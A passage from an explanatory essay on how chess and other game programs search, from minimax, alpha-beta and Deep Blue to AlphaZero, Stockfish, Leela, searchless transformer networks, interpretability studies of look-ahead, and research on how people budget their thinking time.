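Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so each of White's moves is worth the lower of its two scores. White plays A because its score, 3, is the highest of these. This method, called *minimax*, works back from the ends of the tree, taking the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where the program moves.

*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same answer with less work. The program examines both replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. It then finds that Black's first reply to B scores 2. B can therefore be worth no more than 2, which is less than A, so the program skips the second reply, which scores 9. The first reply to C scores 0, so the program also skips the second, which scores 7. It examines four of the six final positions, and the other two could not have changed its choice.

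The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it starts with C, then tries B and finally A, each move looks better than the last, and it has to examine all six positions. It also examines all six if it always tries Black's weaker reply first.

Plain minimax evaluates b^d final positions when each position has b moves and the search is d plies deep. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering evaluates only about b^(d/2), because it can examine a single move at every other ply. One refuting reply is enough to reject one of the program's own moves. With 35 moves in each position, a four-ply search falls from about 1.5 million final positions to 2,449. For the same amount of work, the program can search roughly twice as deep.

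Ordering moves perfectly would require already knowing the best move, so programs make a good guess. They try captures early, along with moves that refuted a similar line elsewhere in the tree. They also search one ply deep, then two, then three, and use each result to order the moves for the next search. The shallow searches take little time compared with the deep one.

Type B programs and full-width programs with alpha-beta both have to estimate which moves are promising. A bad estimate can make a type B program discard the best move, but it only slows down a full-width program with alpha-beta.

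### Why full-width search won

Early programs did not settle whether type A or type B was better. According to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, a type A program at Los Alamos searched four plies in 12 minutes on a reduced 6-by-6 board and could beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched four plies of full chess in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger.

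In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their selective chess program to search full-width. In 1976 its successor, Chess 4.5, won the Class B section of a tournament against people. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, examined about 100,000 positions a second and looked about eight plies ahead. It won the 1980 world computer championship by beating Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, in a playoff. The programmers of Cray Blitz, which won the next championship, had also started with selective search and found that the time it saved was often not worth the risk.

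The risk of discarding the best move grows with the length of the line. Suppose a program's selection rule keeps the best move 95 per cent of the time. The chance that it keeps the best move at every step of a six-ply line is 0.95^6, or about 74 per cent. Not every omission changes the program's choice, but one that does can lose the game. Shannon recognised this problem and warned that a move that appears to give away a piece is often very strong.

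Masters also consider only some of the possible moves, usually without missing a good one. If Gobet is right, a grandmaster's selection draws on about 150,000 chunks, whereas the early programs had a short list of rules. The success of type A therefore showed that programmers could not yet write a good enough selection rule, not that selective search was a bad strategy.

### What Deep Blue added to speed

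Deep Blue's reputation for winning by brute force has some basis. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that with its predecessor, Deep Thought, he wanted to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The 1997 version of Deep Blue contained 480 chips he had designed for chess.

In 2002 Hsu and his colleagues Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane published a fuller description of the machine, titled *Deep Blue*. During the 1997 match, the machine searched an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, and it could approach 200 million in quiet positions. In three minutes it could typically search every line to about 12 plies, except those that alpha-beta eliminated.

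Deep Blue searched some lines more deeply than others. When a move was forced, or much better than the alternatives, the machine searched further along that line. These *extensions* could add many plies to a sequence of checks and threats, but they left less time for searching other lines. Shannon's first requirement for a type B program was that it follow forcing lines to a sensible stopping point, and his second was that it discard unpromising moves. Deep Blue met the first but mostly not the second.

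Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, including pinned pieces, trapped pieces, weaknesses around the king and pawns with a clear path to promotion. The designers set most of the patterns' weights by hand, with help from grandmasters. To save time, each chip first computed a quick score from the most important features, and computed the slower ones only if they might affect the result. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book for the machine, which used statistics from 700,000 master games as a guide when the book ran out.

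It is hard to say how much each part contributed. Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Before the rematch, the designers made the machine faster and enlarged its evaluation function, and a six-game match cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### AlphaZero's search

Full-width search did not work well in Go. The board has 361 points, so a player has hundreds of legal moves for much of the game, and nobody had written a fast and reliable evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes how *Monte Carlo tree search* changed this from 2006. It sampled only some of the moves and did much better in Go than minimax. Early programs finished the game many times with more or less random moves and counted the wins, so they needed no evaluation function. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs and then stalled. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which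 combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1.

AlphaZero, its successor, plays chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a position and gives two outputs. The *policy* is a probability for each legal move, and the *value* is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. (A network that gives only the first output is a *policy network*, and it can choose moves without any search.)

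The network starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are worthless. AlphaZero then plays against itself, running 800 simulations of its search before every move. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the predicted value v is close to the actual result z. The second is small when the policy p gives high probability to the moves favoured by the search, as recorded in π. The third discourages extreme values of the network's parameters, θ. Because search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone, the policy improves by learning to predict what the search will choose. The better policy then guides a better search. In chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 specialised processors.

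Google DeepMind (2018) describes the algorithms as having no knowledge of the game beyond its basic rules, which is nearly true. The designers also matched the network's input to the grid of the board and adjusted random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, but they supplied no piece values or human games.

During play, each simulation starts from the current position and follows the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the second term as

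U = C × P × √(visits to the current position) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P is the probability that the policy gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. C controls how much the search explores. U is large for a move to which the policy gave a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows. In the example below, the search has visited the current position 100 times and C is 1.25.

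| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| Second | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.188 | 0.238 |
| Third | 0.02 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.125 | −0.075 |

The next simulation tries the second move, although the first has the better average. If the averages stay the same, the search returns to the first move after seven more visits to the second. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. A high average is less reliable, since it could come from one or two lucky evaluations.

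C grows slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.95 after 20,000. A university course, ÚFAL's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), points out that the AlphaZero papers contain no experiments to support these constants and no explanation for modifying the standard formula. The formula works, but nobody derived it as the best way to divide a search among moves.

Averaging can choose a different move from minimax. In the small tree above, plain averages would make A worth 4, B 5.5 and C 3.5, so White would choose B and Black would play the reply that scores 2. AlphaZero avoids this because its simulations concentrate on the opponent's better replies. If nine in ten visits after each move go to Black's better reply, A averages 3.2 and B only 2.7. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also suits neural networks because errors in their evaluations tend to cancel out,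 whereas minimax picks out extreme scores and so can carry the largest error back to the current position.

In their 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions, which included a fixed minute for each move and little memory. The later paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, with three hours for each game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

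AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. Even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so about a ten-thousandth of the positions, AlphaZero won more games than it lost. Each evaluation by its network took far more computation than one of Stockfish's, so AlphaZero did not necessarily use less computation overall, but it was much more selective about which positions it evaluated.

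Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach" and trace it to Shannon. The comparison is fair for selection. A trained policy selects moves in a way that the rules of early type B programs could not, and it plays a role similar to a master's pattern recognition. But AlphaZero would have examined about 35 million positions in the time de Groot's grandmasters took to mention 35.

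### Stockfish and Leela today

The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features, as Deep Blue had done. In 2020 its developers added a neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, and they later removed the handwritten evaluation. The network is small and runs on an ordinary processor. Its first layer adds together one list of numbers for each piece, chosen by where the piece stands in relation to the king. When a piece moves, the program subtracts the list for the old square and adds the list for the new one, so it can reuse most of its previous calculation. It has to recalculate more only when a king moves, because the lists depend on the king's position.

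Stockfish still uses alpha-beta, but its search is no longer close to full-width. On a desktop computer, it often reports a depth of 30 plies within a minute or two. A full-width search to that depth, with 35 moves in each position and perfect move ordering, would take about 90 million years at 100 million positions a second. Stockfish reaches that depth by cutting most of the tree without proof that the cuts are safe.

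Two of its methods already appear in the version that Silver and colleagues describe. *Null-move pruning* lets one side pass. If that side's position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the program stops searching that position, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. This assumption fails in *zugzwang*, where a player would be better off not moving, so the program avoids the method where zugzwang is likely. With *late-move reductions*, the program searches moves late in the ordering less deeply. If one turns out better than expected, the program searches it again to a greater depth.

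The developers test such rules by having versions of Stockfish play each other, often for tens of thousands of games, and keep those that improve the results. A rule that sometimes misses the best move can pass this test if it saves enough time elsewhere. A 30-ply search that skips nearly all of the tree is selective by any ordinary standard. Chess Programming Wiki calls most present-day programs closer to type A with some characteristics of type B, which describes their origins well but understates how selective they are now.

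Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that volunteers built from the published description of AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, along with a large network that runs best on a graphics processor. Its newer networks are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, also combines a large network with Monte Carlo tree search.

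Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main competition for chess engines, in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish then won every season until at least the end of 2024, usually beating Leela in the final. The organisers start games from unbalanced openings because the two engines would draw almost every game from the normal starting position. Machines can therefore reach comparable competence by different computational strategies.

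Plaat classifies game programs by how they select moves, combine scores and evaluate positions. The table applies his scheme to the programs described here.

| Program | Moves it follows | How it combines scores | How it evaluates a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Nearly all, with forcing lines extended | Minimax | Rules with weights set mostly by hand |
| Early Monte Carlo Go programs | Those that do well in samples | Average | Results of random games |
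| AlphaZero and Leela | Those that the policy and earlier visits favour | Average | Large trained network |
| Stockfish today | A small selection, to varying depths | Minimax | Small trained network |

Stockfish's success weakens the argument that neural networks need a search that averages their evaluations. In 2017 Silver and colleagues noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had never kept up with those that used faster, handwritten evaluations. Within three years, Stockfish had a network fast enough to change that. Stockfish's developers have also trained its networks on positions from Leela's games, so the two engines now share some chess knowledge but still search differently.

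### Looking up perfect play

Shannon also considered a machine that would barely calculate, instead looking up the correct move in a dictionary of every possible position. He estimated that chess has about 10^43 positions, far too many for a dictionary of the whole game, but the method works for positions with few pieces left.

These dictionaries are called *endgame tablebases*, and programmers build them much as the Nim searcher labelled positions in advance. A program lists every arrangement of a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move. It then works backwards by the searcher's rule until it can label no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. When a move captures a piece or promotes a pawn, the program takes the result from a tablebase it has already completed.

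Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except those in which castling is still possible. There are more than 400 trillion seven-piece positions, and a widely used set of tables takes up about 18 terabytes. The longest forced win from a seven-piece position takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A player with the tablebase can play any position it covers perfectly by looking one move ahead and comparing the stored results for the legal moves, because all the searching was done when the tables were built.

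Stockfish and Leela can both consult tablebases during a search. When a line reaches a position in the tables, the engine uses the stored result instead of evaluating the position or searching further. It may choose a move by combining its network's estimates for some lines with exact results for others.

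## Can a network play well without searching?

Unlike a tablebase, a neural network that plays whole games without searching constantly reaches positions for which it has no stored result. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a network could play.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of chess moves. For every position in 10 million Lichess games, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for training. During a game, the program gives the network the current position with each legal move in turn and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never examines the opponent's replies.

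The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so memory alone cannot explain the score. In blitz games on Lichess, where players have a few minutes each, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level.

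### What the rating rests on

The rating of 2895 comes from 174 games in which the network played only humans. When it played almost entirely against other programs, its rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at punishing tactical mistakes, and most of the network's losses to them could each be due to a single blunder.

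The network also had help from Stockfish. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 per cent, however many moves it took, so the network's scores did not separate quick wins from slow ones. It sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish also scored them as winning, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. A search therefore chose some of the moves behind the rating, although Stockfish's help cannot explain how the network reached winning positions.

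The 2299 figure is more useful for comparisons with other programs, because researchers who have since built stronger searchless networks use it as the fixed point of their rating scale. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported a rating of 2385, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reported 2466. Both papers tested two ways of playing. The program can play the policy's top move, which takes one run of the network, or it can evaluate the position after every legal move and choose the best move. Monroe and Chalmers describe the second method as emulating a one-ply search, so calling it "searchless" is slightly inaccurate.

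| Program | How it chooses a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network | Policy's top move | 1777 |
| AlphaZero's network | Best value after one ply | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | Search with 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela's network, 2024 test | Policy's top move | 2292 |
| Leela's network, 2024 test | Best value after one ply | 2418 |
| Leela | Search with 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | Best score among legal moves | 2299 |
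| Stockfish 16 | Search for 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Network of Monroe and colleagues | Policy's top move | 2374 |
| Network of Monroe and colleagues | Best value after one ply | 2466 |

The last two ratings come from a separate tournament and have a margin of error of about 36 points. Even so, searchless play does not seem to have become much stronger since 2024, when Leela's network already scored 2418. But it now takes much less computation. Monroe and colleagues estimate that their policy needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations to choose a move, compared with 427 billion for Ruoss and colleagues' network.

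Search still adds a great deal. With 400 simulations, AlphaZero gained 478 points over its network's best searchless result, and Leela gained 440.

### Moving the search into training

The network of Ruoss and colleagues plays without searching, but it learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. Producing the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, or about 24 years. Doing a large computation once and reusing the results is called *amortisation*. A Nim player does the same by working out all the winning positions before the game and memorising them.

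AlphaZero trains its policy to predict the moves that its own search favours, so the policy learns to approximate the search's results without running it. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games in which Leela searched 600 positions before each move. Even when these programs play without searching, they rely on skill they gained from search during training.

The version of Stockfish that supplied the training data was rated 2711, about 400 points above the network. Better data might not have closed the gap. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a smaller network on estimates that Stockfish had spent ten times as long computing, it solved about as many puzzles as it had with the original estimates.

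Training on ordinary games may also leave a network poorly prepared for unusual ones. A version with 9 million parameters was rated 2054 at normal chess but only 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. The two ratings come from different pools, so the exact size of the drop means little. A program that searches can work out what follows from an unfamiliar position, and this result raises the question of whether a network can do anything similar without searching.

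### How to look for look-ahead inside a network

A network that never builds a game tree might still compute the consequences of future moves as it processes a position. Leela's policy network is a good place to look for this computation. Its most studied version is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. It keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates them. Components called attention heads carry information between squares. The activations for a square mostly concern that square, so researchers can examine what the network has stored about, say, h4.

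*Probing* tests whether a network's activations contain particular information. Researchers record the activations in thousands of positions and train a second, very simple model, called a probe, to predict something from those activations, such as a later move. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, though the network may not be using it. A probe can also learn some of the answer by itself, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random settings for comparison.

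*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses what it has stored. Researchers run the network on two positions that differ in one detail. They then run it on the first position again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the second run. If the network's choice of move changes, the activations they replaced helped produce the original choice.

### Evidence from Leela's network

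In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Leela's policy network. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a much weaker network could solve, since these might not require look-ahead. Of the rest, they kept only the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious.

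In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that the weaker network hardly responded to. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move.

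Patching the square where the player's next move would land, such as h4 in the example, reduced the log-odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, which would take a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. By comparison, the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the alteration, had an average effect of 0.55, which would take 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

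They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square where the player's second move lands back to the square where the first move lands. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, and zeroing only the one that links these two squares reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. The researchers blocked these heads from carrying information away from the later landing square, to make it harder for the network to compute what a rook, for example, would do after landing there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A probe identified the later landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with randomly set weights.

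This is good evidence that the network uses information about a move two plies later. But the puzzles were unusually favourable. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent replied on the square the player had just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47 per cent before the researchers selected the puzzles. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. The study did not establish how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions or test whether it compares different lines.

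Cruz (2025) took up the second question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and also looked for longer lines of play. Probes found information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting each side's moves separately and the move about to be played as the first. The signal for the seventh move was weak, and Cruz thinks this is near the network's limit.

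In five-ply puzzles, the effect of patching the last move's landing square depended on where the earlier moves had landed. The effect was strong if the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to, but almost absent if the player's last move captured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The same pattern appeared earlier and later in the move sequences, which suggests that the network reuses some mechanisms at different depths.

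To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz found 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about half. Disrupting the square where one line would continue often made the network more likely to choose the other. We would expect this if the network compared the two lines, at least when there were only two serious candidates. Cruz nevertheless concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

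### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

Even if a network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) sent the activations from each layer of Leela's network straight to the part that chooses a move, to see what the network would play if its later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but then lost first place. The researchers used nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

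The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. As before, cutting the attention link that Jenner and colleagues had identified made the correct move less likely. But 87.3 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers gave more weight to keeping its own king safe and limiting the opponent's threats.

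The researchers then shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the look-ahead.

That is plausible, but there is also a simpler explanation. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making any player more aggressive should help it solve them. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in a general set that it had not solved at any layer. The change must therefore do more than recover answers the network had already found.

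The final layer's preference for safety leads it to discard some correct solutions, but the layer also makes the network much stronger overall. Removing it lowered the network's rating from 2268 to 1670. Explicit search could correct most of the layer's mistakes. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that Leela uses to generate training data gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits.

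### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have found clearer signs of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a separate model to predict the effects of its actions. They found internal plans for pushing boxes to targets, and they could steer the network's behavior by altering those plans. This goes further than showing that a probe can predict the network's next actions.

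Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues examined a similar network in more detail. They report that it builds paths forwards and backwards, drops weaker alternatives, and solves more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving. Conventional search programs also do all of these things.

Unlike Leela's network, the Sokoban networks are recurrent, which could matter here. They run the same layers repeatedly and carry information from one step to the next, so they can improve a plan over time. Leela's network passes each position through its 15 layers once, however difficult the position is, and cannot extend a promising line by computing for longer.

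### Search or a collection of heuristics?

Leela's network could be performing a compressed form of search. It stores information about future moves, uses that information to choose the present one, and seems to reuse the same mechanism for later moves in a line. Or it could have learned many heuristics, as language models seem to have done for some arithmetic. A heuristic for detecting when a sacrifice on g6 would allow checkmate on h4 would also need information about both squares, so probing and patching could give positive results even if the network never worked through the moves in order.

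The evidence about the opponent's replies poses a difficulty for the first reading. Minimax judges a move by the opponent's best answer to it, yet neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found a large separate effect from patching the square of a reply. Cruz's probes did detect information about replies, so the network may use it in a way that patching one square at a time cannot reveal. The network's dependence on particular patterns of captures and checkmates also fits a collection of specialised rules. But the network has heads that follow how pieces move, and it reuses mechanisms at different depths, which suggests something more general than a separate rule for each tactic.

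The two readings can both be partly right. The network may look ahead along a few familiar kinds of line and rely on heuristics for everything else. This would count as look-ahead in tactical positions, but it is much more limited than the search that Stockfish or Leela's full engine does. If the network could do the same search internally, adding 400 simulations should not have raised its rating by 440 points.

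Unfamiliar positions could help distinguish the two explanations, as a rule change did for the two Nim players. A network that works out consequences from the way pieces move should handle these positions better than one that depends on patterns from ordinary games. Poor results in Fischer random chess suggest that one network relied on patterns, but it had less than a tenth as many parameters as Leela's, and Ruoss and colleagues did not test it for internal look-ahead. Cruz suggests testing this more directly by looking for the same mechanisms under slightly different chess rules.

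## Why does the cost of computing favour different strategies?

A search with 400 simulations makes Leela much stronger than its network alone, but it takes hundreds of times as much computing. The search is worthwhile for an engine with a minute to spare, but not for a player whose clock is about to run out.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a general way to judge such exchanges. As Russek and colleagues explain, the idea is to treat a computation as a decision like any other, worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The *value of computation* is

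E[value of the move chosen after computing] − value of the move one would choose now − cost.

E stands for the average over everything the computation might reveal, weighted by how likely each result is.

Thinking about a decision has value only if it might change the decision. Suppose a player has two candidate moves. Move A gives a 60 per cent chance of winning. Move B gives either 70 or 30 per cent, with equal probability, and the player could find out which by thinking for a minute. Without thinking, the player would choose A, because B gives only a 50 per cent chance on average. After thinking, the player would choose B half the time and A the other half, for an average of 65 per cent. The minute therefore gains 5 percentage points, minus whatever the player loses by having less time for later moves. If B gave either 55 or 45 per cent, the minute would gain nothing, because A would be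 better in both cases.

Working out this value also takes time, and so would deciding whether to work it out. *Bounded optimality* avoids this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single computations. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would get better results on average in the same environment. This standard already accounts for time wasted on choosing what to compute, because that waste leads to late or bad moves. The best program may well use a crude rule, such as spending a fixed fraction of the remaining time on each move.

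Under bounded optimality, the best strategy also depends on the machine. A program that is best for a fast processor with little memory may be a poor choice for a slow processor with a lot of memory. Cognitive scientists apply the same reasoning to people and call a strategy *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation. A habit can be resource-rational if it leads to roughly the same choices as calculating the best use of these resources would, so they don't assume that people do the calculation.

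### The same depth from very different budgets

A simple calculation shows how much the best strategy can depend on speed. All the figures in it are assumptions. A chess position has 35 legal moves. A machine examines 200 million positions a second for three minutes, or 36 billion in all, which is the total that the Washington Examiner gave for Deep Blue. A person examines 100 positions in the same time. If a player considers b moves in every position and can afford to examine N positions at the ends of the lines, the depth in plies is

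d = log N / log b.

| Positions examined | Moves considered in each position | Depth (plies) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 billion | 35 | 6.8 |
| 36 billion | 2 | 35.1 |
| 100 | 35 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 6.6 |

The person looks almost as far ahead as the full-width machine while examining 360 million times fewer positions, because they consider only two moves in each position. A person who considered every move would see little more than one ply ahead.

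Selection must be accurate because errors compound over a line of moves. As with the early selective programs, a rule that keeps the right move 95 per cent of the time preserves a six-ply line only 74 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the line survives 94 per cent of the time. This is one reason years of learning patterns could help a person more than learning to calculate somewhat faster.

A machine that also considered two moves in each position could look 35 plies ahead, but the 95 per cent rule would keep a line of that length only 17 per cent of the time, and the better rule 70 per cent. Full-width search gives up most of that depth but misses nothing within the depth it reaches. With good move ordering, alpha-beta roughly doubles the depth of full-width search, to about 13 plies, without adding any risk. In principle, alpha-beta could also help a person, but only one who could remember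 which lines it had ruled out.

Full-width search, which tries every move, makes sense for a fast machine with a poor rule for selecting moves, while a slow player has hardly any alternative to selection. A better rule can make selective search the better option for a machine, as it did for Stockfish, and so can a different game. In Go, where each position has roughly 250 moves, a full-width search of 36 billion positions would reach a depth of only 4.4 plies. Plaat recalls that his generation of programmers grew up believing that a program must try every move, because a harmless-looking move may lead to a deep attack, but in Go trying every move made the search too shallow.

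Real search is less regular than this. The masters in Gobet's experiment considered about three first moves, and followed some lines much further than others. If the person's 100 positions have to include those along each line as well as those at the end, the depth falls to about 5.7 plies. Mistakes in selection may also cluster, since a player who misunderstands one position will probably misunderstand the next. These complications change the figures but hardly affect the comparison, because a full-width search with 100 positions would still be almost useless.

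### Do people think longer where it pays?

A player who can search so few positions should search where it is most likely to improve the move. Russek and colleagues tested this with 12.49 million games that people played on Lichess in 2019, under 11 different time limits. They left out the first 14 plies, which players often know by heart, and everything after the 75th.

For each position, they estimated how much a player could gain by thinking. They took the move that Stockfish preferred after looking one ply ahead, as a stand-in for a choice made with little thought, and compared it with the best move that a 15-ply search could find. Using the results of real games, they converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning. The benefit of computation was then

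benefit = chance of winning with the deep search's move − chance of winning with the shallow search's move,

with the deep search supplying both chances.

In one of their examples, the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that moving the queen away from Black's king would let White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so the benefit of thinking is large. In another, both searches choose the same capture, so the benefit is zero.

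Players thought longer when the benefit of doing so was greater, under all 11 time limits. As the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points, the average time for a move rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and 0.67 seconds in one-minute games, which in both cases is about 1 per cent of a player's starting time. The increase was steepest for small benefits and then levelled off.

The relation was stronger in higher-rated players, although Russek and colleagues describe the difference as modest. This difference could have been an artefact if Stockfish's one-ply choices resemble the first thoughts of strong players more than those of weak ones. The researchers therefore replaced Stockfish's choices with those of a program trained to imitate lower-rated players, and found the same pattern. Knowing when to think seems to be a small part of chess skill, alongside the recognition and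 look-ahead that psychologists have usually studied.

Players cannot know what they will gain from thinking until they have done it, so the researchers also calculated an expected benefit. They took the five moves that the shallow search scored highest and treated each move's true value as uncertain, with a bell-shaped spread around its shallow score. The expected benefit is high when several moves look about equally good and any of them might turn out to be best.

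This measure predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It worked even when the deep search confirmed the shallow search's choice, because players still took longer if the alternatives had looked close. This makes sense, since they couldn't have known beforehand that their first choice was right. However, the researchers set the spread for each move from the difference between its shallow and deep scores, so the calculation still used some information that no player could have had.

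We cannot tell what people compute from how long they think. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) used a mobile phone puzzle to try to measure how far ahead people plan. Players draw a path through a grid to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. They have 60 seconds and earn more points for faster solutions. They can undo part of the path, but this takes time.

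The researchers wrote a planner that finds the shortest path to any n gems, follows it, and then plans again. When n is 1, it always goes to the nearest gem, which in some puzzles leads to a dead end. A puzzle's required depth is the smallest n with which the planner can solve it. The researchers made 90 puzzles with required depths from 1 to 8, and didn't tell the players which depth each puzzle required.

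The analysis covered 65 people who had tried at least 80 of the puzzles. For each puzzle, the researchers counted the gems that people collected before first turning back, and identified which of the eight planners made those counts most likely. In every group of puzzles, this was most often the planner with the required depth. A planner that adapted its depth to the puzzle also matched people better than any planner with a fixed depth.

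This suggests that people plan only as far as they need to, but two things weaken the evidence. The comparison used only the number of gems, so people who took quite different routes could count as having the same plan. The planners also fitted people's behaviour better when the researchers let them make occasional random moves, but the adaptive planner then no longer did reliably better than one that always planned eight gems ahead.

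The study also doesn't show how people would know what depth of planning they need. They might judge it from a first impression of the grid. Or they might avoid having to estimate the difficulty by making a short plan and, if it fails, extending it until it works, much as a chess program searches one ply, then two, then three.

People seem to look only a few moves ahead in new games, and this may be a sensible choice too. Looking further ahead takes far more computation, and a beginner's idea of a good position may be too rough to make it worth the effort.

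### Training or search?

A player can also do much of the computing before the game begins, through training for a network or practice for a person. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a program can give up in exchange for more training when playing Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

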